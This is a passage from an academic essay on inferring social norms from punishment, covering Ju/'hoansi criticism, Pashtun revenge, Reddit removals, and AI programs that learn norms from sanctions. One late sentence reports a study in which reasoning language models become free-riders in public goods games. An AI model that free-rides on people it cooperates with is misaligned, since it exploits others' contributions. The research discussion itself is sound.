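The most detailed record of everyday criticism comes from the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering when the research began. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, took notes on 308 conversations in 1974 and 1996–97. She recorded who criticised whom, who joined in and what happened over the following days, weeks or months. Criticism occurred in 171 conversations (56%) and praise in 22 (7%).

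About a fifth of the criticism took the form of mocking, joking or pantomime. Most of the rest was open complaint or harsh criticism, and 2% of cases included violence. People who complained harshly were unlikely to share food with the target until they had calmed down, so verbal criticism could have material consequences.

Wiessner considered most of the criticism a legitimate response to a breach. According to the Ju/'hoansi, 6% of criticisms came purely from jealousy, usually disguised as an accusation of greed or of acting like a "big shot". In all of these cases, others eventually told the complainer to be quiet and called the accusation unfair. An outsider could have mistaken the accusation for enforcement if she hadn't heard the reply.

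Support from several people was a useful but imperfect sign of legitimate enforcement. Jealousy over possessions accounted for 7 of the 53 issues that individuals raised alone (13%), compared with 8 of the 182 raised by groups of three or more (4%). A newcomer who trusted every group would sometimes have joined one motivated by jealousy.

In her later work on the Enga, Wiessner writes that competition and jealousy prompted about 30% of the gossip among the Ju/'hoansi. The two figures may count different things, because a rival can complain about a real breach. In one village, people repeatedly accused an ageing leader of hiding food and taking more than his share, and much of the criticism was about how much tea and sugar he secretly consumed. Wiessner thought the real issue was a power struggle. A learner could still infer from the accusations that people ought to share, since his opponents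 were unlikely to choose a complaint that nobody cared about. But to predict whom his opponents would accuse next, she would have to know who their other rivals were.

### When silence is not disagreement

The Ju/'hoansi often kept quiet about breaches they condemned. Groups delivered the criticism in 128 cases, but everyone present took part in only 43 of them. Some people disagreed with the criticism. Others thought it was deserved but stayed silent out of loyalty to a relative, or so that the offender would still have enough friends to remain in the camp. Nobody punished them for staying out.

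The most respected person in a camp, the recognised owner of the land, was present in 45 of the group cases and refrained from criticism in 28 of them. The Ju/'hoansi expect leaders to mediate, so his silence is weak evidence of whether he thinks someone broke a rule. Likewise, if the oldest fisherman in the village says nothing about a boat that went out in April, the newcomer should find out whether he ever criticises anybody.

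Men also left some kinds of criticism to women, because a quarrel between men was more likely to turn violent. Women made all eight complaints about meat sharing. The men said nothing at the time, but told Wiessner privately that they would give the offender no meat from their next kill. Even a careful observer of conversations would have missed this sanction, and someone who later saw a hunter refuse to share might have mistaken him for the rule-breaker.

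The targets' reactions seldom helped an observer recognise enforcement either. Hart's account of rules suggests listening for excuses, but Ju/'hoansi rarely apologised or defended themselves when accused. In 39% of cases, the target heard the criticism and gave no visible response. One respected cattle owner listened in silence while people accused him of showing off and failing to share. He later said that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave meat to everyone. An observer would have had to be there on both occasions to see this as a response to the criticism.

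The Ju/'hoansi are also a real counterpart to the generous man's case. They criticise people for acting superior, and in the conversations Wiessner recorded, they always did so as a group. They also expect people to share, but they praised generosity in only one conversation. Wiessner explains that praise would raise the giver above others or imply that the receiver owed him something. The lack of praise therefore doesn't mean that people disapprove of giving. A newcomer would learn more about their view of giving by watching what happens to someone who stops.

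The conversations were not a random sample, and one offence could lead to several of them, so the percentages describe the camps Wiessner studied better than they describe the Ju/'hoansi as a whole. She also left out conversations between people who had been drinking, in which jealousy and false accusations may have been more common.

### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that experiments had exaggerated the importance of costly punishment. People in laboratories will give up money to punish a free rider, but he found little evidence that people in small communities regularly make such sacrifices. They have less burdensome methods, such as gossip, ridicule and avoidance, and they can act together.

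Some of Wiessner's findings support him. Only 5 of the 32 cases of criticism for stinginess, greed or laziness concerned people who worked too little, although every camp had capable people who produced far less than others. The Ju/'hoansi mostly left them alone, but such people had lower standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. Molho and colleagues also note several societies in which third-party punishment seems to be rare or absent.

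One reply is that punishers do sometimes suffer serious harm. A Turkana man who beats a deserter risks making an enemy. Wiessner found that 11 of 124 cases of group punishment had bad consequences for the punishers, from tense relations to the loss of a camp member. She argues that punishers usually suffered little because the Ju/'hoansi had found ways to limit the harm, such as sharing the task among all adults and starting with jokes. A threat can also work even if people seldom carry it out, so rare punishment may still influence behaviour.

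The reply shows that costly punishment exists, but Guala's objection still holds for much of daily life. The objection matters to the newcomer because she has treated a large sacrifice as a sign that the punisher isn't trying to get ahead. She will seldom see such a sacrifice in a place where people mostly punish each other with jokes and gossip. An envious neighbour can make a joke as easily as anyone else, so she will have to rely more on who joins in and how others reply.

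She should also allow for slow sanctions. If a man gives nothing to the common store and nobody scolds him, the village may still have a rule about giving. Over the next few years, she could see whether anyone crews for him, lends him a boat or wants him as a son-in-law.

### Badal and the obligation to retaliate

Pukhtunwali, the moral code of the Pashtun tribes, demands violent revenge (*badal*) for certain wrongs. Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, describes *badal* as a deterrent against dishonesty. As in the invented example of a duty to avenge a brother, a learner who dismissed such revenge as a private quarrel would miss the duty to respond, and perhaps also a rule against the original wrong.

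Otto uses a mathematical model to explain why a community might require revenge. One player, the truster, offers another a reward *r* for being honest. If the other player is honest, he receives *r* and the truster keeps 1 − r. If he cheats, he gains 1 and the truster loses 1. The truster may then pay to impose a loss of *P* on him, and some people hear what happened. Where people expect honesty towards everyone, the smallest reward that keeps the other player honest is

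r = (1 − P)(1 − β) / (1 − β(1 − g)).

Here *β* is how much a player values the next round compared with this one, and *g* is the share of other people who hear about his conduct. Suppose *β* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1. With no threat of revenge, the truster must offer 0.53 and keeps 0.47. If everyone expects the truster to impose a loss of 0.5 on a cheat, he needs to offer only 0.26 and keeps 0.74.

Once the victim has lost the money, he would still be better off doing nothing than taking revenge. The model uses beliefs about honour to explain why he might take revenge anyway. Where people believe that a decent man avenges a wrong, they conclude that a victim who does nothing has no morals and won't retaliate next time either, so others can cheat him safely. Where people believe that a man's moral standing depends only on his own conduct, not on what others do to him, they don't draw that conclusion,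 and in the model nobody takes revenge.

A newcomer can ask whom people would blame if nobody took revenge, and can also look at how people treat a victim who did not retaliate. If they respect his restraint, revenge is probably optional. If they start to treat him with contempt or take advantage of him, he has probably failed in a duty, and the next man who takes revenge may be acting partly to avoid the same treatment.

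Otto reports that data from 128 preindustrial societies and 272 present-day regions strongly support the model's predictions. But such comparisons can't establish causation, and most of the data concern norm enforcement in general, not revenge for cheating. Other evidence about honour is weaker. Molho and colleagues found only two studies that directly compared punishment in groups with different concerns about honour, and neither found the expected difference. The newcomer would therefore do better to ask about the particular village than to assume that people with a reputation for honour will approve of revenge.

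### Removed comments on Reddit

Online communities produce far more sanctions than any anthropologist could record. The website Reddit is divided into discussion groups called subreddits, each with its own rules and moderators. Moderators can remove comments, and members can vote comments down or report them to the moderators.

In 2018, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues used removed comments to infer Reddit's norms. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes the method, which began with over 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. For each subreddit, a computer program predicted which comments its moderators would remove. The researchers then selected comments that at least 85 of the 100 programs predicted would be removed. They sorted these by topic, read them and identified eight *macro norms*, which most of the subreddits share.

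Some of the norms are unsurprising, such as those against racist and homophobic slurs. Another concerns political comments about Donald Trump, but some subreddits removed comments that supported him and others removed comments that opposed him. A learner who pooled all the removals might conclude that Reddit forbids discussion of Trump. The rule in each subreddit may have been closer to "do not argue against the majority view here", so the learner needs to know where a comment appeared to learn from its removal.

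Removals of comments that criticise or abuse moderators are harder to interpret. Members may agree that nobody should abuse volunteers who keep the discussion civil, but moderators also benefit from silencing their critics. Moderators in every subreddit have this interest, and the programs will have learned any resulting bias from their decisions, so agreement between 85 programs doesn't rule out this explanation.

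As with the wronged owners of fishing grounds, more data of the same kind would not solve this problem, because a shared rule and the moderators' self-interest would lead to the same removals. A learner could find out more by checking whether moderators also remove insults against ordinary members, and by reading what members say about removals in places where those moderators have no power.

### Comments that nobody removed

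A list of removals also leaves out the breaches that moderators missed or tolerated. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used expanded definitions of the eight macro norms to find such breaches in comments from 97 popular subreddits. The researchers point out that some subreddits deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments that most others forbid, and that a comment can follow every macro norm and still break a local rule.

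An invented example shows why the missed breaches matter. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 comments break a rule, and moderators remove one in ten of these and, by mistake, one in 200 of the rest. They will remove 50 comments that broke a rule and about 48 that did not, so nearly half of the removals are mistakes. The odds that a comment broke a rule are still 20 times higher once it has been removed. But they fall by only about 10% if it is left up, so a learner should not assume that the community accepts every surviving comment.

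Moderators may also disagree about the same comment. If several of them judged the same comments without seeing one another's decisions, Dawid and Skene's method could estimate how often each one makes mistakes. A learner can't estimate this from a public record that shows only that a comment was removed, and not who removed it.

Reports and downvotes may not be independent judgments, because members can coordinate them. For example, twenty people who dislike a writer can agree to report everything she posts. If moderators hurriedly remove a comment because of those reports, the learner may count twenty-one independent sanctions, though all of them stem from the same grudge.

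Downvotes are harder to interpret because they come without a stated reason. A member may vote a comment down because it breaks a rule, because it is wrong or dull, or because he dislikes the writer. Downvoting also takes almost no effort, so a downvote is weak evidence of how strongly he feels.

### What a log leaves out

If Wiessner's notes had been a record like Reddit's, with only a date, the target's name and the fact that somebody had criticised him, the jealous complaints would have looked the same as the others, because the record would have left out the people who told the complainer to be quiet. The relatives who stayed silent out of loyalty would have looked as if they disagreed, and the cattle owner's gift of meat would not have appeared.

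Three kinds of information are missing. What people say can show which act they are responding to. Past interactions can show whether there was an earlier quarrel and whether the punisher has ignored the same act by someone else. Bystanders' reactions can show whether the community accepts the sanction, provided the learner knows whether people there normally speak up.

Online records sometimes preserve all three. Moderators may give a reason for a removal, older comments may show that two members have been quarrelling for months, and others may protest or thank the moderator. In some respects, a learner who can read such a discussion knows more than the newcomer on the beach, who arrived too late to hear about the wedding. But people may also discuss a removal in private messages, or leave the subreddit without saying anything. If all the members who objected have left, those who remain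 will seem to agree with the moderators, and the learner cannot tell from their comments that anyone disagreed.

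## Artificial learners that infer norms from sanctions

Researchers have built programs that, like a newcomer, watch a group and try to work out what it forbids. Most of these programs had less information than a bare list of removed comments would provide. They could detect that one simulated character had struck another, and perhaps what the scene had looked like just before, but they had no record of reasons or old quarrels. Such a program might go wrong in a group that punishes its generous members, has one persistent bully, or has punishers who make random mistakes. Even where researchers did not test these cases, one can predict much of what would happen from the way each program learns.

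### Players that learn from zaps

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained simulated players in two computer games. In one game, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group eats best if everyone plants the same colour. Half of the players get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that a player could spend eating.

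Players can zap one another with a beam, and they learn whom to zap. One zap freezes the target for 25 time steps. If the target is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is out of the game for another 25 steps.

1. Whenever one player is close enough to zap another, the game records what the first player could see and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. Every player receives the whole record, including events it was too far away to see.
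2. Each player uses the record to train a *classifier*, a neural network that predicts from a picture of the scene whether a zap will follow. Players change colour according to what they last did, so the picture shows who has been planting red berries and who has only been eating.
3. A player earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts a zap, and pays a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not.
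4. After 50 million time steps, the researchers freeze the classifier so that it stops learning.

In twenty runs of the berry game, groups with classifiers usually settled on one main colour and earned more than groups without them. The number of zaps did not fall, so the improvement must have come from a change in how players used them. Some groups settled on blue, which no player preferred.

The classifier defines a breach only by what the group tends to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues defend this approach with the example of a car horn. A driver may honk to admonish someone or to warn of danger. People can usually tell which from the context, and a driver can add a rude gesture to make a reprimand clear. But someone may feel punished by a honk that was only a warning, and the overall pattern of honking changes how people drive, whatever each driver meant.

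That justifies ignoring motives when predicting how people will drive, but not when learning what they disapprove of. Suppose drivers honk to warn anyone backing out of a blind driveway. A self-driving car with this kind of classifier would learn that backing out attracts honks, and its bonus would then train it to honk in disapproval at people who do so. It would also count every silence as approval, although a driver may stay silent because he is afraid of the other driver.

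Zaps are ambiguous in the same way, because a player can zap a rival just to reach a berry first, which is aggression rather than enforcement. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first pattern the classifier learns may simply be that players zap whoever might compete for a nearby berry. If so, the bonus would reward players for treating competition as an offence.

### How a bully could make a rule

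In training, the researchers gave scenes that ended in a zap the same total weight as scenes that did not, although they used 32 of the first kind for every 1,024 of the second. Let *f* be the share of zap scenes that look a certain way, and *g* the share of peaceful scenes that look the same. The ideal classifier then gives such a scene a score of

f / (f + g).

The score is above one half, and the classifier predicts a zap, whenever zaps are more common in such scenes than average. Random errors that affect everyone equally raise both the average and the rate in each kind of scene, so with enough data they should do little harm.

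A bully is more dangerous. Suppose fourteen of fifteen players zap everyone 2% of the time, whether or not they planted red, but the fifteenth zaps players who have just planted red 80% of the time. Red players are then zapped in about 7% of encounters and everyone else in 2%, so the classifier learns that planting red is forbidden. The public record includes who fired, but the classifier does not use this and so cannot discount the bully. The bonus then gives the other fourteen players a reason to zap red players too. If they do, one player's dislike becomes a group practice, and newcomers cannot tell where it came from.

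Whether a classifier learns that generosity is acceptable depends on how common low contributors are. In the sixteen cities, players punished low contributors on 46% of opportunities and generous ones on 18%, compared with about 22% overall. A classifier trained on these punishments would correctly learn that the group disapproves of giving too little, and it would treat generosity as acceptable because 18% is below the average. If low contributors made up only 5% of the opportunities and everyone's punishment habits stayed the same, the average would fall to about 14%. The classifier would then learn that generosity is forbidden, because 18% is above that average.

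Something like this may have happened in the other game, in which players have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning, the group's earnings rose early and then fell quickly. They suggest that cooperators still received stray zaps after free riding had declined, so the classifier began to recommend punishing cooperators, or that the classifier lost its ability to recognize free riding once it had few examples left. The experiment did not determine which explanation is right.

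### Programs that calculate the odds of a rule

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combined two kinds of evidence that earlier programs had used separately. Some of those programs inferred norms from whatever regularly came before a sanction, which works badly in a group that mostly obeys its rules. Others inferred norms from what people always did or always avoided, which works badly in a group that often breaks its rules.

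The simulated agents travel through a network of points. A candidate rule might forbid one point, or require anyone leaving one point to go straight to another. The learner compares each candidate with the hypothesis that there are no rules. It updates the odds after every journey it observes, based on which route the traveller chose and where along the way somebody sanctioned him.

A learner can't always identify a rule from the routes travellers take. If travellers can reach their destination only through point B or point C and they always choose C, the group may forbid B or require C. The difference doesn't matter here, because both rules lead to the same behaviour.

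To interpret sanctions, the learner uses three probabilities: that someone sees a breach, that someone who sees it responds, and that someone punishes a traveller for a reason unrelated to any norm. Cranefield and colleagues give malice and the punisher's personal values as examples of such reasons. In the earlier odds formula, *e* is the product of the first two probabilities, and the background rate *b* is the third. If people see 60% of breaches and respond to half of those, *e* is 0.3.

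This learner allows for people who punish when no norm has been broken, but it assumes one small rate of such punishment for the whole population. It also treats all sanctions as the same signal, so it cannot tell enforcement from a private attack from the act itself.

An error in the assumed rate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a learner using this odds formula sees people punish 18 of 100 generous acts. It starts with even odds that the group forbids generosity and assumes that *e* is 0.3.

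| Assumed background rate | Each punished act multiplies the odds by | Each unpunished act multiplies them by | Odds of a rule against generosity after 100 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 0.7 | About 150 to 1 in favour |
| 10% | 3.7 | 0.7 | About 300 to 1 against |

The people behave identically in both rows. With the lower rate, the learner becomes almost certain of a rule because it has no other way to explain so many punishments.

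A bully causes a different error. The learner cannot tell who sent a signal, so it treats three attacks by one man like attacks by three unconnected people and becomes far too confident that a rule exists. It might not be able to correct the mistake by observing travellers' routes, because travellers who fear the bully will avoid the places he guards just as they would avoid forbidden ones.

### Learning from what people avoid

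Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, left sanctions out altogether. Their learner assumes that everyone pursues their own interests within a shared set of rules. If it sees someone walk past ripe apples on another agent's land, self-interest does not explain the choice, but a rule against taking those apples does. For each candidate rule, the learner calculates

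new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the action if the rule holds.

The probability comes from working out how an agent who knew the rule would plan. The agent is more likely to choose better plans but not certain to, so one odd choice does not eliminate a candidate rule.

In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five rules, and a newcomer watched them to work out which of 68 candidate rules were real. After 300 time steps, it had found an average of 83% of the real rules. Earlier systems that learned from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules the newcomer adopted were real, and only 6% were real when the experienced agents followed just one rule.

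Some of the false rules were near-duplicates of real ones. Others prohibited things that the agents had never done for reasons unrelated to any rule. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% polluted. The agents had never done so because one of them always kept the river cleaner than that. The newcomer also tended to miss a real rule that farmers must pay the agent who cleans. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence that the rule did not exist.

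This learner would probably cope well with random punishment, which gives people no consistent reason to change what they do. It would also be unlikely to infer a rule against generosity. People who give little because they fear punishment behave as self-interest would predict anyway, so their stinginess is weak evidence of a rule. The learner might still miss a norm in favour of giving.

But the learner would misread the strong man who keeps everyone away from his favourite spot on the beach. People who pass up good fishing there seem to act against their own interests, which a shared prohibition would explain. To avoid this mistake, the learner would need to consider the candidate explanation "stay away while he is here" and then see what people do when he leaves.

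Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions in future work. Agents might take apples from a thief in retaliation, or because a rule requires them to punish thieves. A learner that saw only one victim take apples back from a thief could not tell which, so it would also have to see what agents do when the thief has robbed somebody else.

### A definition based on disapproval

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) explain how people decide what to do differently in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They compare a person to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In their theory, people act by completing a pattern, as if answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?"

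The theory defines a *sanction* as an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. It need not hurt the target or even reach him. If a woman tells her friends that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, she has sanctioned him although he will never hear of it, because her friends learn what she thinks a prime minister should not do. The formal definition requires that remembering the disapproval make a listener less likely to do the same thing:

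P(act | memories including the disapproval) < P(act | the same memories without it).

A *convention* is a pattern that people repeat because of precedent. Behaviour is *normative* if a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it, or discourages the alternative, across a large population of people who are mostly strangers. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) keeps these definitions in a shorter account of the theory.

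In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues claim that onlookers learn the same thing from a sanction whatever the sanctioner's reason for it. They mainly contrast people who want to teach with people who want to show that they belong to a group. The claim is plausible for those two motives, since someone who scolds others to look loyal has to scold them for something the group condemns. It is much less plausible for envy and revenge. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, students learned less from the same reproach when it came from a victim, and Radkani and colleagues found that people learned less from an authority they thought was biased.

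The definitions ignore motives but still exclude some false norms. One bully's habit is not a norm unless others copy it. A feud between two families may involve much disapproval, but it is not a norm because strangers do not join in. The experiment by Masclet and others suggested that fines imposed out of envy may convey no disapproval, in which case they would not count as sanctions.

A misleading record can make it hard for a learner to tell whether a pattern has these properties. Leibo and colleagues note that huge numbers of people on social media may share an angry post while giving up almost nothing, which creates an illusion of unanimity. A learner that judges a convention by its number of precedents would count every share as a precedent.

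Both papers conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms. In the 2024 paper, the conjecture assumes that the newcomer already understands which acts are sanctions and completes patterns much as the locals do. Leibo and colleagues illustrate what happens otherwise with the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada and repeatedly misunderstood their warnings about displaying emotion in public. Her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she realised what she was doing wrong.

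| Approach | If a group punishes generous members | If there is one persistent bully | Allowance for error | Punisher's motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Learns that generosity is forbidden if people punish it more often than average | Learns his dislikes as rules | No explicit error rate, but uniform errors cancel out | Not modelled |
| Cranefield and colleagues | Depends on the assumed background rate | Counts each of his attacks as separate evidence | One rate for everyone | Not modelled |
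| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Learns little either way | Learns a rule against whatever people avoid out of fear | Allows for imperfect choices | Not modelled, as there are no sanctions |
| Leibo and colleagues | A norm only if the sanctions convey disapproval and are conventional and widespread | No norm unless others copy him | No error rate | Treated as irrelevant to what onlookers learn |

*The second and third columns follow from how each approach works, not from experiments.*

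Unlike the model that Radkani and colleagues fitted to human observers, none of these approaches estimates why a particular punisher acted. An artificial learner could use that model's calculation, but it would need data on who punished whom and how they had interacted before.

### Language models as punishers and observers

Language models can take in kinds of information that the earlier programs lacked, such as an accusation, an excuse or the story of a quarrel at a wedding. They have also learned a good deal about human customs from their training, so a model that had never encountered this village would probably still rate a closed season as more likely than a rule against the east side of the beach. The same knowledge could mislead it in a place with unusual customs, as Briggs's upbringing misled her.

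Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to simulate the participants in an earlier experiment by Jordan and colleagues. In the first stage, a player with $10 gave nothing to a partner, and an uninvolved agent could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. In the second stage, another agent learned what the uninvolved agent had done and decided how much money to entrust to it.

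The results depended heavily on the instructions. At first, every agent punished the selfish player. Some declined to do so only after Cross and colleagues gave the agents different backgrounds and personalities. A learner should therefore hesitate to count ten copies of one model as ten witnesses when they all condemn an act. They may be more like Carl and his cousins, who always gave the same verdict.

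The agents that had to decide whom to trust did not initially distinguish between punishers and non-punishers either. When Cross and colleagues also prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was, they sent 22% more money to agents that had punished.

A language model can use an act of punishment as evidence about the punisher, at least when told to think about the punisher. But the player in the first stage always gave nothing, so the agents only learned about punishments for selfish acts. They never had to judge someone who had punished a generous player or taken revenge for an earlier act.

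Cross and colleagues also compared public with private punishment. When nobody would find out, the agents punished significantly less often, but a substantial amount of punishment remained. The researchers take this to suggest that people punish partly for their reputation and partly from moral conviction. They had already chosen instructions that made the agents reproduce human results, but the result for private punishment is a prediction that still has to be tested on people. It also doesn't show that a model has moral convictions, since a model trained on human writing may just reproduce what people usually do in such stories.

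Results from one kind of model may not apply to another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes how reasoning language models become free-riders in public goods games. A learner that watched such models could see little cooperation even if people cooperated often in the same game. Similar behaviour can also have different causes, so *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates the emergence of norms in societies of language models by mechanism.

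### What a direct test would look like

Vinitsky and colleagues, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, and Cross and colleagues did not test whether a learner could separate enforcement from retaliation. The berry game could be adapted to test this. In one version, experimenters would program players to zap anyone who eats without planting. In the other, each player would zap only those who ate berries that player had planted. The experimenters would adjust the two versions until free riders were zapped the same number of times in both.

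The learner would have to predict what happens when a free rider meets a player whose berries it has never eaten. That player should zap the free rider in the first version but not in the second. A learner that only counts how often free riders get zapped would make the same prediction in both versions and so be wrong in at least one, but a learner that also tracks whose berries each player ate could get both right.

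The experimenters could give a language model stories that differ in a single detail. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd did this with the Turkana, asking them about two warriors who had contributed little to a raid, one a coward and the other merely unskilled. People were more willing to criticise the coward, refuse to lend him an animal or keep him from marrying their daughter. Leibo and colleagues cite this as evidence that the Turkana were responding to the breach of a norm and not to the lack of skill.

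Experimenters could give a model several versions of the story of the cut net and, after each one, have it estimate how likely the village is to have a closed season. In the first version, the cutter has no history with the owner. In the second, the owner humiliated the cutter's brother the year before. In the third, the cutter has also ignored two other boats that went out in April. The model's estimate should fall as the evidence of a grudge builds up. The experimenters could then have the cutter shout "Nobody fishes in April" in every version, to test whether the model gives his words more weight than the fact that he ignored the other two boats.
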